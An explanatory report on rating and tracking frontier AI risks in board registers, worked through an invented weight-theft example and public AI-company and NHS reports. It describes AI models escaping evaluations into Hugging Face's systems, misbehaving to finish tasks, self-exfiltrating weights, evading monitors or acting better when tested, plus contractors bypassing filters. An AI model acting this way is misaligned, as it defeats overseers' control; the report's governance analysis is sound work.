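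Writing cause, event and consequence on separate lines makes it easier to see where each safeguard acts. All three safeguards here act before the weights are stolen, so they lower the likelihood. Nothing in the entry lowers the severity, which stays at 5. The filters that stop customers from asking about nerve agents would not help because, as Gomez and colleagues note, safeguards on a model's behaviour do not protect its weights from theft.

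Without safeguards, every serious attempt would succeed, so the inherent likelihood is the chance that a foreign service makes a serious attempt this year, which the security team puts at 40%. The evidence has to show how well the safeguards perform, not just what they are. For example, Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists two-party controls, access checks for each user and multifactor authentication among the protections for its models, but a director would still want to know how often testers had got past them.

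The company also can't tell until April whether it is obeying its own rule. The model has passed the 60% mark, so the company needs to show that no more than 1 in 20 simulated thefts succeed, but it has not yet run any simulations.

The rating pairs the chance of a theft with the worst credible result, so a hurried reader could take it for an 11% chance of mass death. Most thefts would probably not end that way. In the worked example of a limit on catastrophic risk, the security team put the yearly chance of a theft leading to at least 1,000 deaths at 1 in 20,000. With an 11% chance of theft, that implies that about 1 theft in 2,200 would have such a result. The entry should also give this figure. Estimating it means making a large claim about what an intelligence service would do with the model, which a security team isn't especially well placed to do.

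### From test results to a residual rating

Capability tests come first, because they show what a thief or a misuser would gain. The results can easily be too low, so Campos and colleagues want testers to aim for an upper estimate of a model's abilities and to try as hard as a real attacker would, including by giving the model extra computing time. They also want developers to repeat the tests, since people find new tools and prompts that make an existing model more capable.

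The relevant abilities depend on the risk. For theft or weapons, testers look at hacking and biology. For sabotage by the model, they have to ask whether it could do harm unnoticed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its Claude Mythos Preview model covers the model's ability to reason in ways humans cannot follow, to keep secrets, and to take "careful and decisive action".

Tests of the safeguards come next, and small samples make their results uncertain. The alarm in the specimen entry failed in 5 of 20 attempts, or 25%, but the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Some results also go out of date faster than others. Gomez and colleagues expect evidence about filters and refusals to lose its value quickly, because attackers keep finding new ways round them, whereas logging and access controls change more slowly. A year-old test of the approval rule might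 therefore still be informative, though a filter test of the same age probably isn't.

The security team then has to combine the safeguards, and this is where it could go badly wrong. The approval rule failed in 40% of attempts, the data cap in 30% and the alarm in 25%. If the failures were independent, the chance that a thief beat all three would be

0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 3%.

Multiplying by the 40% chance of a serious attempt gives 1.2% a year. That is likelihood 2 and a score of 10, so the risk would already be medium and within the company's tolerance.

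But the testers started from an ordinary employee's account. An administrator can approve requests, raise the data cap and silence the alarm, so a thief who controls an administrator's account defeats all three safeguards at once. Suppose a serious attacker has a 25% chance of getting such an account. The chance of success is then

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.03) ≈ 27%,

and the yearly chance of theft is about 11%. That is likelihood 3 and a score of 15. The whole difference between "high" and "medium" comes from one assumption about whether the safeguards fail separately. Where nobody has looked for shared weaknesses, a cautious rule is to count only the best safeguard. The alarm alone, with its 25% failure rate, would give a 10% yearly chance of theft, which is also likelihood 3.

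The calculation also shows where to spend money. If the company made the alarm twice as reliable, the yearly chance would fall only from 10.9% to 10.5%. Halving the chance that a thief controls an administrator's account would reduce it to about 6%. Cutting the number of staff who can read the weights helps with this if some administrators lose access, and a director might ask whether any do.

Several safeguards have failed together at Anthropic. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, describes the failure in its headline and a second one, both on platforms that Anthropic's contractors used. In the second, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was running without the filters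 that block dangerous biology. The access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any model weights. Multiplying the failure rates of the access controls, the filters and the monitoring would have made it seem extremely unlikely that all three would let the same people through.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic had published a rating of "very low" at the time and later corrected it. A rating of the risk that remains after safeguards assumes that the safeguards are switched on everywhere, which is evidently worth checking.

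Finally, the author should state how confident they are in the rating. In the specimen entry, the 40% chance of an attempt and the 25% chance of a compromised administrator are both judgements. If reasonable estimates range from 20% to 60% for the first and from 10% to 50% for the second, the yearly chance of theft runs from about 2.5% to 31%, and the score could be 10, 15 or 20. A board that saw only "15" would not know that the security team could not rule out a rating of "very high".

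Better tests would narrow that range, but for some risks the tests are getting less informative. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in what its models could do. Once a model passes nearly all of a test, the next model's score can hardly rise. A risk officer should no longer rely on such a test as a key risk indicator (KRI), even if it still produces a score.

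### What the scoring grid hides

The 5 by 5 grid is easy to read, but much of the information it omits is about the rare disasters a board most needs to see. For example, two risks could each kill 2,000 people, one with a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year and the other with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. On average, the first would kill 10 people a year and the second 0.002, a 5,000-fold difference. The grid rates both as 1 × 5 = 5, or "low", because each has a yearly chance under 1%.

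The "low" rating is misleading because a 1 in 200 chance of 2,000 deaths is 50 times the 1-in-10,000 limit in the worked example. The grid also doesn't show improvement. A company could spend years making the event 5,000 times less likely, and its directors would still see a 5 in every report.

That bottom row covers a wide range of likelihoods. Campos and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failures, which is fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. An aircraft a thousand times more dangerous would still belong in the bottom row, because its chance of a catastrophic failure in a year of continuous flying would be under 1%.

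A grid can even put risks in the wrong order. A 6% yearly chance of 11 deaths scores 3 × 3 = 9, or medium. A 0.9% yearly chance of a million deaths scores 5, or low, although it amounts to an average of 9,000 deaths a year, compared with fewer than one for the "medium" risk. This happens because severity level 5 has no upper limit. It doesn't matter for most companies, because they aren't capable of killing a million people.

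Multiplying the levels distorts the score further, because they are ranks, not quantities. In the theft entry, the safeguards reduced the yearly chance of theft from 40% to 11%, a drop of nearly three-quarters, but the score fell by only a quarter, from 20 to 15. If the company then reduced the chance from 11% to 6%, the score would stay at 15.

These complaints are old. Ziosi and colleagues, citing Cox (2008) and Aven and Reniers (2013), warn that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources, both of which a board does with its register.

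Defenders of the grid reasonably reply that it is quick, makes people consider likelihood and severity separately, and lets a director take in twenty risks on one page. According to Ziosi and colleagues, IEC 31010, the standard on risk assessment techniques, still includes the likelihood–consequence grid, though it also allows more than one value per risk and asks for a format that suits the risk. The EU's Code of Practice accepts grids too, whether they use words ("probability: unlikely") or ranges of percentages and euros. Defenders could add that nobody can distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe from a 1 in 100,000 chance, so a coarse grid accurately reflects how little anyone knows.

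The last argument is the best of these, but it supports giving a range, and a single cell doesn't show how wide that range is. The grid seems acceptable as a front page if the estimated range is printed next to each score, but it seems a poor basis for dividing up a budget.

Wider bands fix the worst of the compression. If each level of likelihood is ten times the one below, starting at 1 in 1,000,000, then 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000,000 are three levels apart. If severity also rises tenfold per level, the board can add the two numbers instead of multiplying them, and the totals will rank risks roughly by expected deaths, though two risks with the same total can differ by almost a hundredfold. These logarithmic bands also require estimates of very small probabilities, which are the hardest to make.

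Scenario models are one way to estimate a risk. Nuclear engineers work backwards from an accident to the faults that could cause it, and forwards from a fault to everything that might follow. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and co-authors that starts by choosing representative scenarios and breaking each into steps. Analysts estimate how each step would go without AI, find test scores that indicate how much a model would help, and combine the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For the theft entry, the steps might be recruiting an administrator, reaching the weights, getting them out unnoticed and then using them. A director could dispute the estimate for any one step much more easily than a bare "3" for likelihood.

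Such a model is only as good as its list of scenarios, and Ziosi and colleagues consider capturing how scenarios interact an open problem. A scenario model with ten guessed inputs may look more scientific than the grid without being more accurate.

A safety case sets out an argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. It suits risks that people can reason about but not quantify. Many AI safety cases have rested on inability, the claim that the model is too weak to do the harm in question. Gomez and colleagues note that this argument becomes less useful as models cross higher capability thresholds, and the developer then has to argue that its safeguards work.

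### What the companies' labels rate

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish terms that look like ratings in a risk register, but they belong in different columns. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" are capability levels that describe what a model could do for an attacker without safeguards, so they are closest to the inherent rating. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported. Outsiders could tell from the "Critical" level how strong the safeguards would need to be, but not how much risk would remain with them in place.

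Anthropic's "low" and "very low" ratings are overall judgements that take account of what its models can do, how they behave and what safeguards are in place. Its February report rated the residual risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", the same as for sabotage, and the risk from novel types low "but with substantial uncertainty".

A very capable model behind excellent safeguards could deserve both one company's "Critical" and the other's "very low", so we can't conclude from those labels that the first company was running far more risk.

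For each category, Anthropic considers both its marginal risk and what it calls the absolute level, which is the risk across the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. For weight theft, a board would enter the company's own risk regardless of anyone else's, which is not quite the same as either measure. The summary table gives only one label per category, so readers have to go to the chapters to see what each label covers.

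For sabotage, Anthropic concentrates on cases that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more. A "very low" sabotage risk therefore means a very low chance of harm on that scale, and a fair amount of lesser damage could still occur.

Verbal ratings, like wide cells on a grid, can hide changes in risk. Anthropic has elsewhere rated a risk as very low but higher than for previous models, after seeing that the model was willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic deserves credit for including the comparison, since "very low" alone would have hidden the increase, but it didn't state how large the increase was.

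### How Anthropic argues for a rating

Anthropic's reports are closer to safety cases, and don't multiply likelihood by severity. They have become more elaborate. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) went through possible routes to catastrophe and stated how much reassurance different kinds of evidence gave for each. It found strong reassurance against harm that would need a long, reliable and well-hidden effort by the model, and less against harm from a single action. That distinction shows a director where the evidence is weakest.

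The February report bases its sabotage rating on four claims about Claude Opus 4.6: experience with earlier models and with training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, tests before release found none, the model could not undermine those tests, and it had limited ability to reason covertly or manage long software tasks. The report also takes into account Anthropic's monitoring and security, and considers eight routes to harm, from a model doing deliberately poor safety research to one copying its own weights out of the company. That last route could share a register entry, or at least a cap on outgoing data, with theft of the weights by a state.

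The report also gives conditions under which the rating would change. Anthropic thought catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything the models did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight. A rating could therefore go out of date because staff had started to trust the model more, even if the model had not changed. A key risk indicator for this entry might be the share of important code that no human has read.

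After rating the risks, Anthropic concludes that its continued development and deployment pass "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business lets it do beneficial work. This is a decision to accept the risk, and a register should record it separately from the rating. Otherwise, people who want to go ahead will be tempted to lower the rating to justify the decision.

By August, Anthropic had expanded the sabotage argument to eight claims and placed it under the heading of misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend). According to the August report, unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", but if it did exist, the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low rating for this risk therefore depends on the misalignment being absent, since the safeguards might not hold if it were present.

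Much of the argument depends on its first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight on purpose. If models did have them, clean test results, monitoring that raised no alarms and good behaviour by earlier models would all become weaker evidence of safety. This is the same problem as with the administrator's account, except that the shared weakness here is in the evidence. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

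In the August report, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them where the company was watching, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If monitoring had an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it would have a 97% chance of catching at least one in ten. But if it had a blind spot for that particular behaviour, it would miss all ten. A risk officer could ask for tests that repeat one kind of sabotage many times, as well as tests that try many kinds once.

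METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the tests for misalignment were. A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. METR noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more of the same kind. This is a reason to have less confidence in the "very low" rating, though it doesn't show that the rating was wrong.

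The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Directors can hardly count this review as independent when the question is whether Claude models are trustworthy. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provide a human review for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but had no separate access to the test results and monitoring logs behind it.

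## Setting a target rating and a date

The theft entry scores 15, or "high", but the board tolerates risks only up to "medium". The target is to reduce the score to 10, or "medium", by 30 June 2027. This target is only a plan, whereas appetite and tolerance limit the risk the board will accept.

Organisations sometimes treat the target rating and the risk appetite as the same thing. The audit committee at Royal United Hospitals Bath, a trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), asked for dated actions that would bring each risk "within the risk appetite (target)" or else prompt a review of the appetite. For catastrophic risks, keeping target and appetite separate is safer because they should change for different reasons. A late supplier is a good reason to move a target, but not to accept more deaths. If one number serves as both, moving the target for a late supplier also raises the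 level of risk the organisation accepts.

British government guidance that accompanies the Orange Book similarly distinguishes an organisation's optimal position, where it aims to operate, from its tolerable position, where it is willing to operate given its present constraints. In the specimen, a score of 10 would be tolerable but hardly the "minimal" risk listed in the appetite column, so the company would need another target after June 2027.

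### While the risk is above the limit

Until the target date, the directors can stop the activity, restrict it, or accept the risk for a limited time and record why. If the risk is theft of the newest model's weights, stopping would mean moving them to offline storage and not using the model. Restricting might mean running the model in one data centre for one team. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pacing within a company as a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Stopping and restricting are decisions of that kind, and a register would show how often the board had made them.

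If the directors accept the risk, their note might read: "We accept a score of 15 until 31 January 2027, because the safety team needs this model to test the next one. Until then, this model stays in one data centre. If administrators still have permanent access to the weights on that date, the weights go into offline storage." A director can check in January whether the safety team used the model. The last sentence of the note matters most, because without it the acceptance would probably continue past that date.

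### Taking the theft entry from 15 to 10

Severity stays at 5, so likelihood has to fall to level 2, which means a yearly chance of theft below 5%. The chance of a serious attempt is 40% a year, so the chance that an attempt succeeds has to fall from about 27% to below 12.5%. The plan below runs for twelve months from July 2026, and all its figures are invented.

| Action, owner and date | Cost | Expected effect | Yearly chance of theft afterwards | Evidence |
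|---|---|---|---|---|
| End administrators' permanent access to the weights (head of infrastructure, December) | $3 million, slower repairs | Chance that a thief controls an account that defeats every safeguard: 25% to 15% | 7.0% | Testers with one administrator's password fail to reach the weights |
| Cut the staff who can read the weights from 40 to 10, including most administrators (head of infrastructure, March) | $1 million, delays to some research | The same chance: 15% to 8% | 4.3% | A month of access logs with nobody else in them |
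| Block outgoing traffic unless somebody has approved the destination (chief information security officer, March) | $4 million | Failure rate of the cap on outgoing data: 30% to 10% | 3.6% | A repeat of the earlier 20 tests |
| Hire an outside team to attempt thefts (chief information security officer, from April) | $2 million | None by itself | 3.6% | The team's results |

Anthropic has planned or taken similar actions in practice. Its October 2024 list of planned security measures, which it still publishes (Anthropic, 2026), includes temporary access to model weights with the fewest possible permissions, approval by another employee, and fake model weights to lure intruders. In 2026 Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

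The third action would cost $4 million and lower the yearly chance of theft from 4.3% to 3.6%, just enough to bring theft within its equal share of the board's numerical limit. That share is a 1 in 60,000 yearly chance of mass deaths. At the security team's figure of one such disaster in about 2,200 thefts, a 4.3% chance of theft would mean a 1 in 51,000 chance of mass deaths, and 3.6% would mean 1 in 62,000. The grid alone wouldn't justify the action, because both percentages score 10. A director might also question the expense, since the staff cut lowers the chance of theft by nearly four times as much for $1 million.

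The timing of the work matters too. On this timetable, the chance of a theft during the twelve months is about 8%, because the company spends half the year at the old level. If it finished all three improvements by the end of September, the chance would be about 5%. Both plans reach the same target by the same date, so a board that saw only the target couldn't tell them apart.

Finishing the actions doesn't justify a lower score, because the security team has only guessed their effects. The outside team's attempts are the first test of those guesses. Even 20 failed attempts in a row would be weaker evidence than they seem. If 14% of attempts would succeed, 20 in a row would still fail about 1 time in 20. That success rate means a 5.6% yearly chance of theft, which scores 15. By the same standard, ruling out a success rate of 1 in 8 takes 23 failures in a row.

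The company probably won't get 23 straight failures. Even if the plan works exactly as expected, about 9% of attempts will still succeed, so the chance of such a run is only 12%. The directors can pay for many more tests or ask for a safer plan. They could also lower the score based on the best estimate, provided the entry records that the range still reaches into "high". They shouldn't instead accept a survey in which engineers say they feel safer. METR made a similar objection to Anthropic's February risk report, saying that a survey about the use of its models provided little evidence of the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

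That 9% is also too high under the entry's own rule, which allows no more than 1 in 20 simulated thefts (5%) to succeed. The plan would hit its target and still break the rule. Somebody should notice this in July, before the company has spent the money.

### A more capable model arrives halfway

In January 2027 the company finishes training a much better model. Foreign services want it more, and the security team raises its estimate of the yearly chance of a serious attempt from 40% to 60%. The inherent score rises from 20 to 25. Ending the administrators' permanent access had cut the chance of theft to 7.0%, but it is now 10.5%, almost where it was in July.

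The rest of the plan no longer reaches the target. If every action finishes on time and works as expected, the chance of theft in June will be

0.60 × 0.0892 ≈ 5.4%,

which is likelihood 3 and a score of 15. The head of infrastructure could truthfully report that the work is on schedule, and the company would still miss.

So the security team has to recalculate. Suppose it could require two administrators from separate teams to approve any change to the safeguards, which would cut the remaining chance that a thief has enough control to defeat them all from 8% to 4%. About 5% of attempts would then succeed, just within the 1-in-20 rule, and the yearly chance of theft would be 3.0%, for a score of 10. But this costs another $6 million and takes until September. The directors can keep the new model in offline storage until then, or move the target date from June to September and record a new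 acceptance of the risk. Leaving "June" in the register because the old plan is on schedule would mislead the directors.

A more capable model may also make each theft more dangerous, but the grid can't show this because severity is already at its maximum. If 1 theft in 1,100 led to mass deaths instead of 1 in 2,200, the chance of mass deaths would be 1 in 37,000 even under the improved plan, well over the entry's share of the limit.

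Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run. Developers can often forecast a model's abilities from the computing power and data used to train it, and so estimate which safeguards it will need. The board could then approve the training and the security budget together, while it is still inexpensive to delay one for the other.

### Anthropic's dated goals

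Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to maintain its Frontier Safety Roadmap, share it with the board, and disclose missed goals in its risk reports. The company also promises to try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. The table shows the dated work that had closed by 19 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

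| Goal | Date | Measure | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin ambitious security research | 1 April 2026 | One to three projects under way | Done, logged 2 April |
| Study which customers' data to keep | 1 April 2026 | Internal report, then a new goal or a public decision against one | Done 29 March; no new goal |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Publication | Done, logged 8 July |
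| Study working under extreme security, first phase | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | List of components, early costs and timelines | "Broadly achieved" |
| Prototype a check on which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Working prototype | Done |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic wants the model to follow | 1 October 2026 | Review of training data, tests of behaviour, published findings | Partly done; retired 19 October |
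| Find ways round the weapons filters better than outside hackers do | 1 January 2027 | Match or beat all the entrants in its prize scheme | Done 6 October 2026 |

This is a decent record, and Anthropic keeps the old wording and dates where readers can compare them. It also stated its confidence in most of these goals, which would be good practice for a board register too. The prize-scheme goal has the clearest measure. Anthropic compared an automated system with the best human entry across eight questions and three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The system took a day or two, while the humans took weeks or months.

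The constitution goal is harder to grade. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in much of it, and admits that it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely reviewing training data, which may well have been sensible, since the review had found nothing that existing checks had missed. Still, the company retired the goal 18 days after its due date, and calling it "retired" sounds better than calling it "missed". The next risk report will show whether Anthropic counts it as a failure.

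Anthropic set and graded all these goals itself, which GovAI calls "grading its own homework". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary by Zvi, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending on the goals, which would add the cost column that the public version lacks.

The bigger difference from a register is that the goals measure work, and none sets a level of risk that should remain once the work is done. A system that finds holes in a filter, for example, lowers the risk only when somebody closes them. A company can therefore meet its goals while the risk grows. Anthropic had logged three goals as complete by early July, yet its August report raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). None of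 the three goals was about misalignment, so the higher rating isn't evidence that the work failed. But since October the roadmap has had no dated goal under its alignment heading, although a monitoring goal for January 2027 covers worrying behaviour by AI systems inside the company.

The closest real example to the theft entry is Anthropic's (2026) goal of achieving "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. A majority is an odd measure because Anthropic also writes that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link", and the unfinished items could include that link.

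Other developers have made fewer commitments that can be graded. In March 2026 GovAI was still hoping that they would adopt roadmaps. They did make one promise with a date and a yes-or-no measure. According to Campos and colleagues, 13 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, so there should have been at least 16 by the deadline. A year later GovAI counted 12, including Anthropic's, which suggests that at least four companies had missed the deadline.

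### What public registers show

NHS trusts publish much more. Their boards keep a register called a board assurance framework, with current and target scores for each main risk. Bradford District Care NHS Foundation Trust provides mental health and community services. Its *Board Assurance Framework September 2023* (2023) reported that two risks had reached their target scores and proposed a new structure for the framework, for the directors to approve. Changes like this make it difficult to follow a risk for long.

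The first risk in East London NHS Foundation Trust's *Board Assurance Framework 2021-2022* (2022) was that the trust would lack the capability to support joined-up care. Its target score was 8, but it scored 12 in every period from April 2021 to February 2022. The directors could have asked about this long before February, since the trust's November dashboard already had four 12s in a row. The score may have stayed at 12 because nothing improved, because conditions got worse while the trust worked hard, or because the improvement was too small to change the score on the grid. The target column also has no date, so nobody could say the trust was late in reaching the target.

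A search found no study or audit of how often public bodies reach their target scores, and no published series tracking one risk and its target over several years, though either may exist. Audits tend to assess controls instead, so a hospital could receive a favourable opinion and still miss every target. Internal auditors at Milton Keynes University Hospital, for example, examined a sample of risks with initial, current and target scores, agreed four medium-priority actions with managers, and gave the board "reasonable assurance" that controls were well designed and consistently applied.

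The better registers at least record why a score changed. In May 2025 a committee at Royal Papworth Hospital cut the rating for staff turnover from 15 to 12 because the trust had become better at filling vacancies, so each departure did less harm. A director can dispute that reason, or ask how long vacancies now last. NHS Blood and Transplant's *P-11. Corporate Governance* covers the risk that the board doesn't have full oversight of significant risks, and gives it an inherent score of 25, a residual score of 12 and a target of 4. The evidence for the residual score includes two critical reports by government auditors. AI companies could likewise include evidence that reflects badly on them.

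Public bodies also have risks that grow while they work on them. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reported that its risk about donor numbers had moved into the "Risk Limit", with a score of 16, after it added a new concern about what it could afford. But hospitals usually find out within months whether they were right about staff turnover, while an AI developer may never learn how close it came to losing its model weights.

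### How targets fail

The easiest way for a company to meet a target rating is to raise the target. If it raises the target for theft from 10 to 15, the gap disappears even though the residual score hasn't changed. Directors can see the change only by comparing the latest register with an older copy, so each entry should keep its first target. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months. It argued that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That is plausible, but a director should still ask why a three-day delay called for a three-month extension.

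A company can postpone the date instead. A target of "10 by June" becomes "10 by next June", and if this keeps happening, each new register shows the same unchanged score and a target date that is still a year away. One postponement may be quite reasonable. Anthropic postponed the study of extreme security ten days before its first deadline because it wanted the staff for its wider security work, where it expected a greater benefit. It published the reason and kept to the new date. A second or third postponement should make the board reconsider whether to accept the risk at all. The board can see repeated postponements more easily if the entry shows the original date and how many times it has changed.

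Another failure is to count an action before it works. For example, a company might announce in December that administrators have lost permanent access and lower the score that month, although three of them still have it. In the board papers, the residual score falls on the day of an approval or announcement, with no test after it. The template from Sandwell and West Birmingham Hospitals NHS Trust (2023) helps prevent this by listing existing controls, gaps in those controls and planned actions separately, with a date for each action. Without this separation, outsiders can be unable to tell which actions are complete. Anthropic's 2024 list of measures included removing persistent, high-privilege access to weights, with a note that many of the listed measures were already in place. eSecurity Planet reports that in 2026 the company reduced standing access to systems that contain weights. The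 two may refer to different systems, or the removal listed in 2024 may have taken nearly two years.

Some targets are out of reach from the start. A score of 5 for theft would need a yearly chance below 1%, so if the chance of a serious attempt is 60%, fewer than 1 in 60 attempts could succeed. A target is unreachable if the expected effects of the listed actions don't add up to the gap between the current rating and the target. This may well be the case for theft by states. When Anthropic introduced its current security standard, it described protections against non-state attackers stealing weights, and GovAI cites a claim by the leader of the 2026 policy rewrite that the top grade on RAND's scale isn't possible at present. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, though by October it planned to put some systems into isolated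 environments soon. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so they can mostly vary only how capable their models are. If the board won't accept the remaining risk, it has to restrict or postpone the model, and setting an impossible target only delays that decision.

A company can also reach its target by narrowing its description of the risk. The specimen entry covers a foreign service that bribes an employee or hacks a supplier. If someone deletes bribery from the entry, the rated chance of theft falls even though no safeguard has changed. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. A board that accepts such a change should open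 a separate entry for the insiders, with its own score, owner and date.

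## Tracking the trend and reporting to the board in time

The specimen line has an upward arrow, and a director should be able to ask exactly what rose. In the fictional register from Gomez and colleagues, three of the five arrows have no dated assessment behind them. An arrow like that is only an impression, and a reassuring arrow could lead a board to relax without good reason.

A trend arrow requires at least two measurements each of the key risk indicator (KRI) and the key control indicator (KCI), taken in the same way each time. Incidents and near misses add evidence from outside the tests. A near miss is an event in which a safeguard fails but no harm follows, such as when an engineer discovers that she can copy the model weights without approval and reports it.

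Each kind of evidence can mislead. If the security team replaces a hacking test that has become too easy, the new scores will probably be lower even though the model is no weaker. Running both tests on the same model lets readers compare the old scores with the new ones. Near misses are harder to interpret, because a better alarm finds more of them. Ten that the company's own alarm caught within an hour are less worrying than two that a stranger reported by email, so the entry should also record who or what detected each near miss and how long that took.

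A risk can also grow in a way that no existing indicator measures. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. Such a model may help with biological weapons by using material it is given, even if it learned little about them in training. A test of what the model already knows would show a flat trend. They recommend that testers also look for dangers without working from a fixed list, and that developers redo the risk analysis when testers find a new danger.

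### Four quarters of the theft entry

In the worked example, a more capable model arrived in January 2027. Suppose the directors kept it in use, recorded a new acceptance of the risk and moved the target date from June to September. Their four quarterly reports might contain these invented figures.

| | September 2026 | December 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRI: hardest hacking tests passed | 66% | 66% | 81% | 81% |
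| Yearly chance of a serious attempt | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Inherent score | 20 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 27% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| KCI: simulated thefts that succeeded | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 3 of 30 |
| Near misses (caught by the company's alarm) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) | 5 (4) | 4 (4) |
| Yearly chance of theft | 10.9% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| Residual score | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

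Over the year, the company made a theft attempt much less likely to succeed, while the new model made an attempt more likely. The wide bands of the scoring grid hide both changes, so a director who saw only the last row would think that nothing had happened.

More precise figures don't entirely solve this. The yearly chance of theft was 10.9% in September and 10.5% in January, when the new model had arrived but only the first of the improvements was in place. The residual risk looks flat even to the nearest percentage point, but the directors most needed to know that the company now depended more on its safeguards. If they all failed, the chance of theft would be 60% instead of 40%, and the thief would get a better model. A single → would be accurate for the residual risk but would leave this out, so the register should have one arrow for the danger before safeguards, one for the strength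 of the safeguards and one for the risk that remains. In January the arrows would be ↑, ↑ and →.

January is also missing from the table. The quarterly reports show the chance of theft falling from 7.0% to 5.4%, but between those two meetings it rose to 10.5% and stayed there until the March improvements. The directors in this example knew about the rise because they had to decide what to do with the new model. If the executives had started using it without asking the board, the directors would have seen only steady progress in the March report.

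The rise from 5.4% to 6.0% in June doesn't justify an upward arrow. Three successes in 30 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%, which puts the yearly chance of theft between roughly 1% and 16%. The arrow should stay flat, with that range beside it. But 3 in 30 is also twice what the company's own rule allows, so the directors should hear about the breach of that rule as soon as the testers confirm it, even if the June meeting is weeks away.

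### What an average can hide

The front page should show the worst entry and any entry above its tolerance, rather than an average of the scores, because the average can improve while one risk gets much worse. Suppose that a register has six entries, and in one quarter five improve from 10 to 8 while theft worsens from 15 to 20. The average falls from 10.8 to 10.0, so the overall arrow points down even though theft has become a "very high" risk.

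Averages can also hide gaps in safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of internal cybersecurity evaluations and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this monitoring covered many of its most advanced training runs and "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident happened. A KCI for the share of activity under monitoring could have looked high. A list of what was not monitored would have been more useful, especially since these evaluations ran with reduced safeguards.

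The warning signs were also concentrated in tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, or 22%, but they made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Averaging a measure of misbehaviour across all 898 tasks would have diluted the signal from these 198.

### How much can change between meetings

A quantity that doubles every *T* months grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in *t* months. The table shows this factor for three assumed doubling times and three common reporting intervals.

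| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Four months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Three months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

The first row is based on an estimate, cited by Gomez and colleagues, that the computing power used to train notable AI systems has doubled roughly every six months. They treat computing power as a proxy for capability. The other rows show what happens if a company's own indicator grows faster. Because computing power is an input and the estimate covers many developers' systems, a board can't learn from it what its own company's newest model can do. Risk also doesn't necessarily double when capability does. A company's own indicators will also tend to jump when a new model finishes training and stay flat in between.

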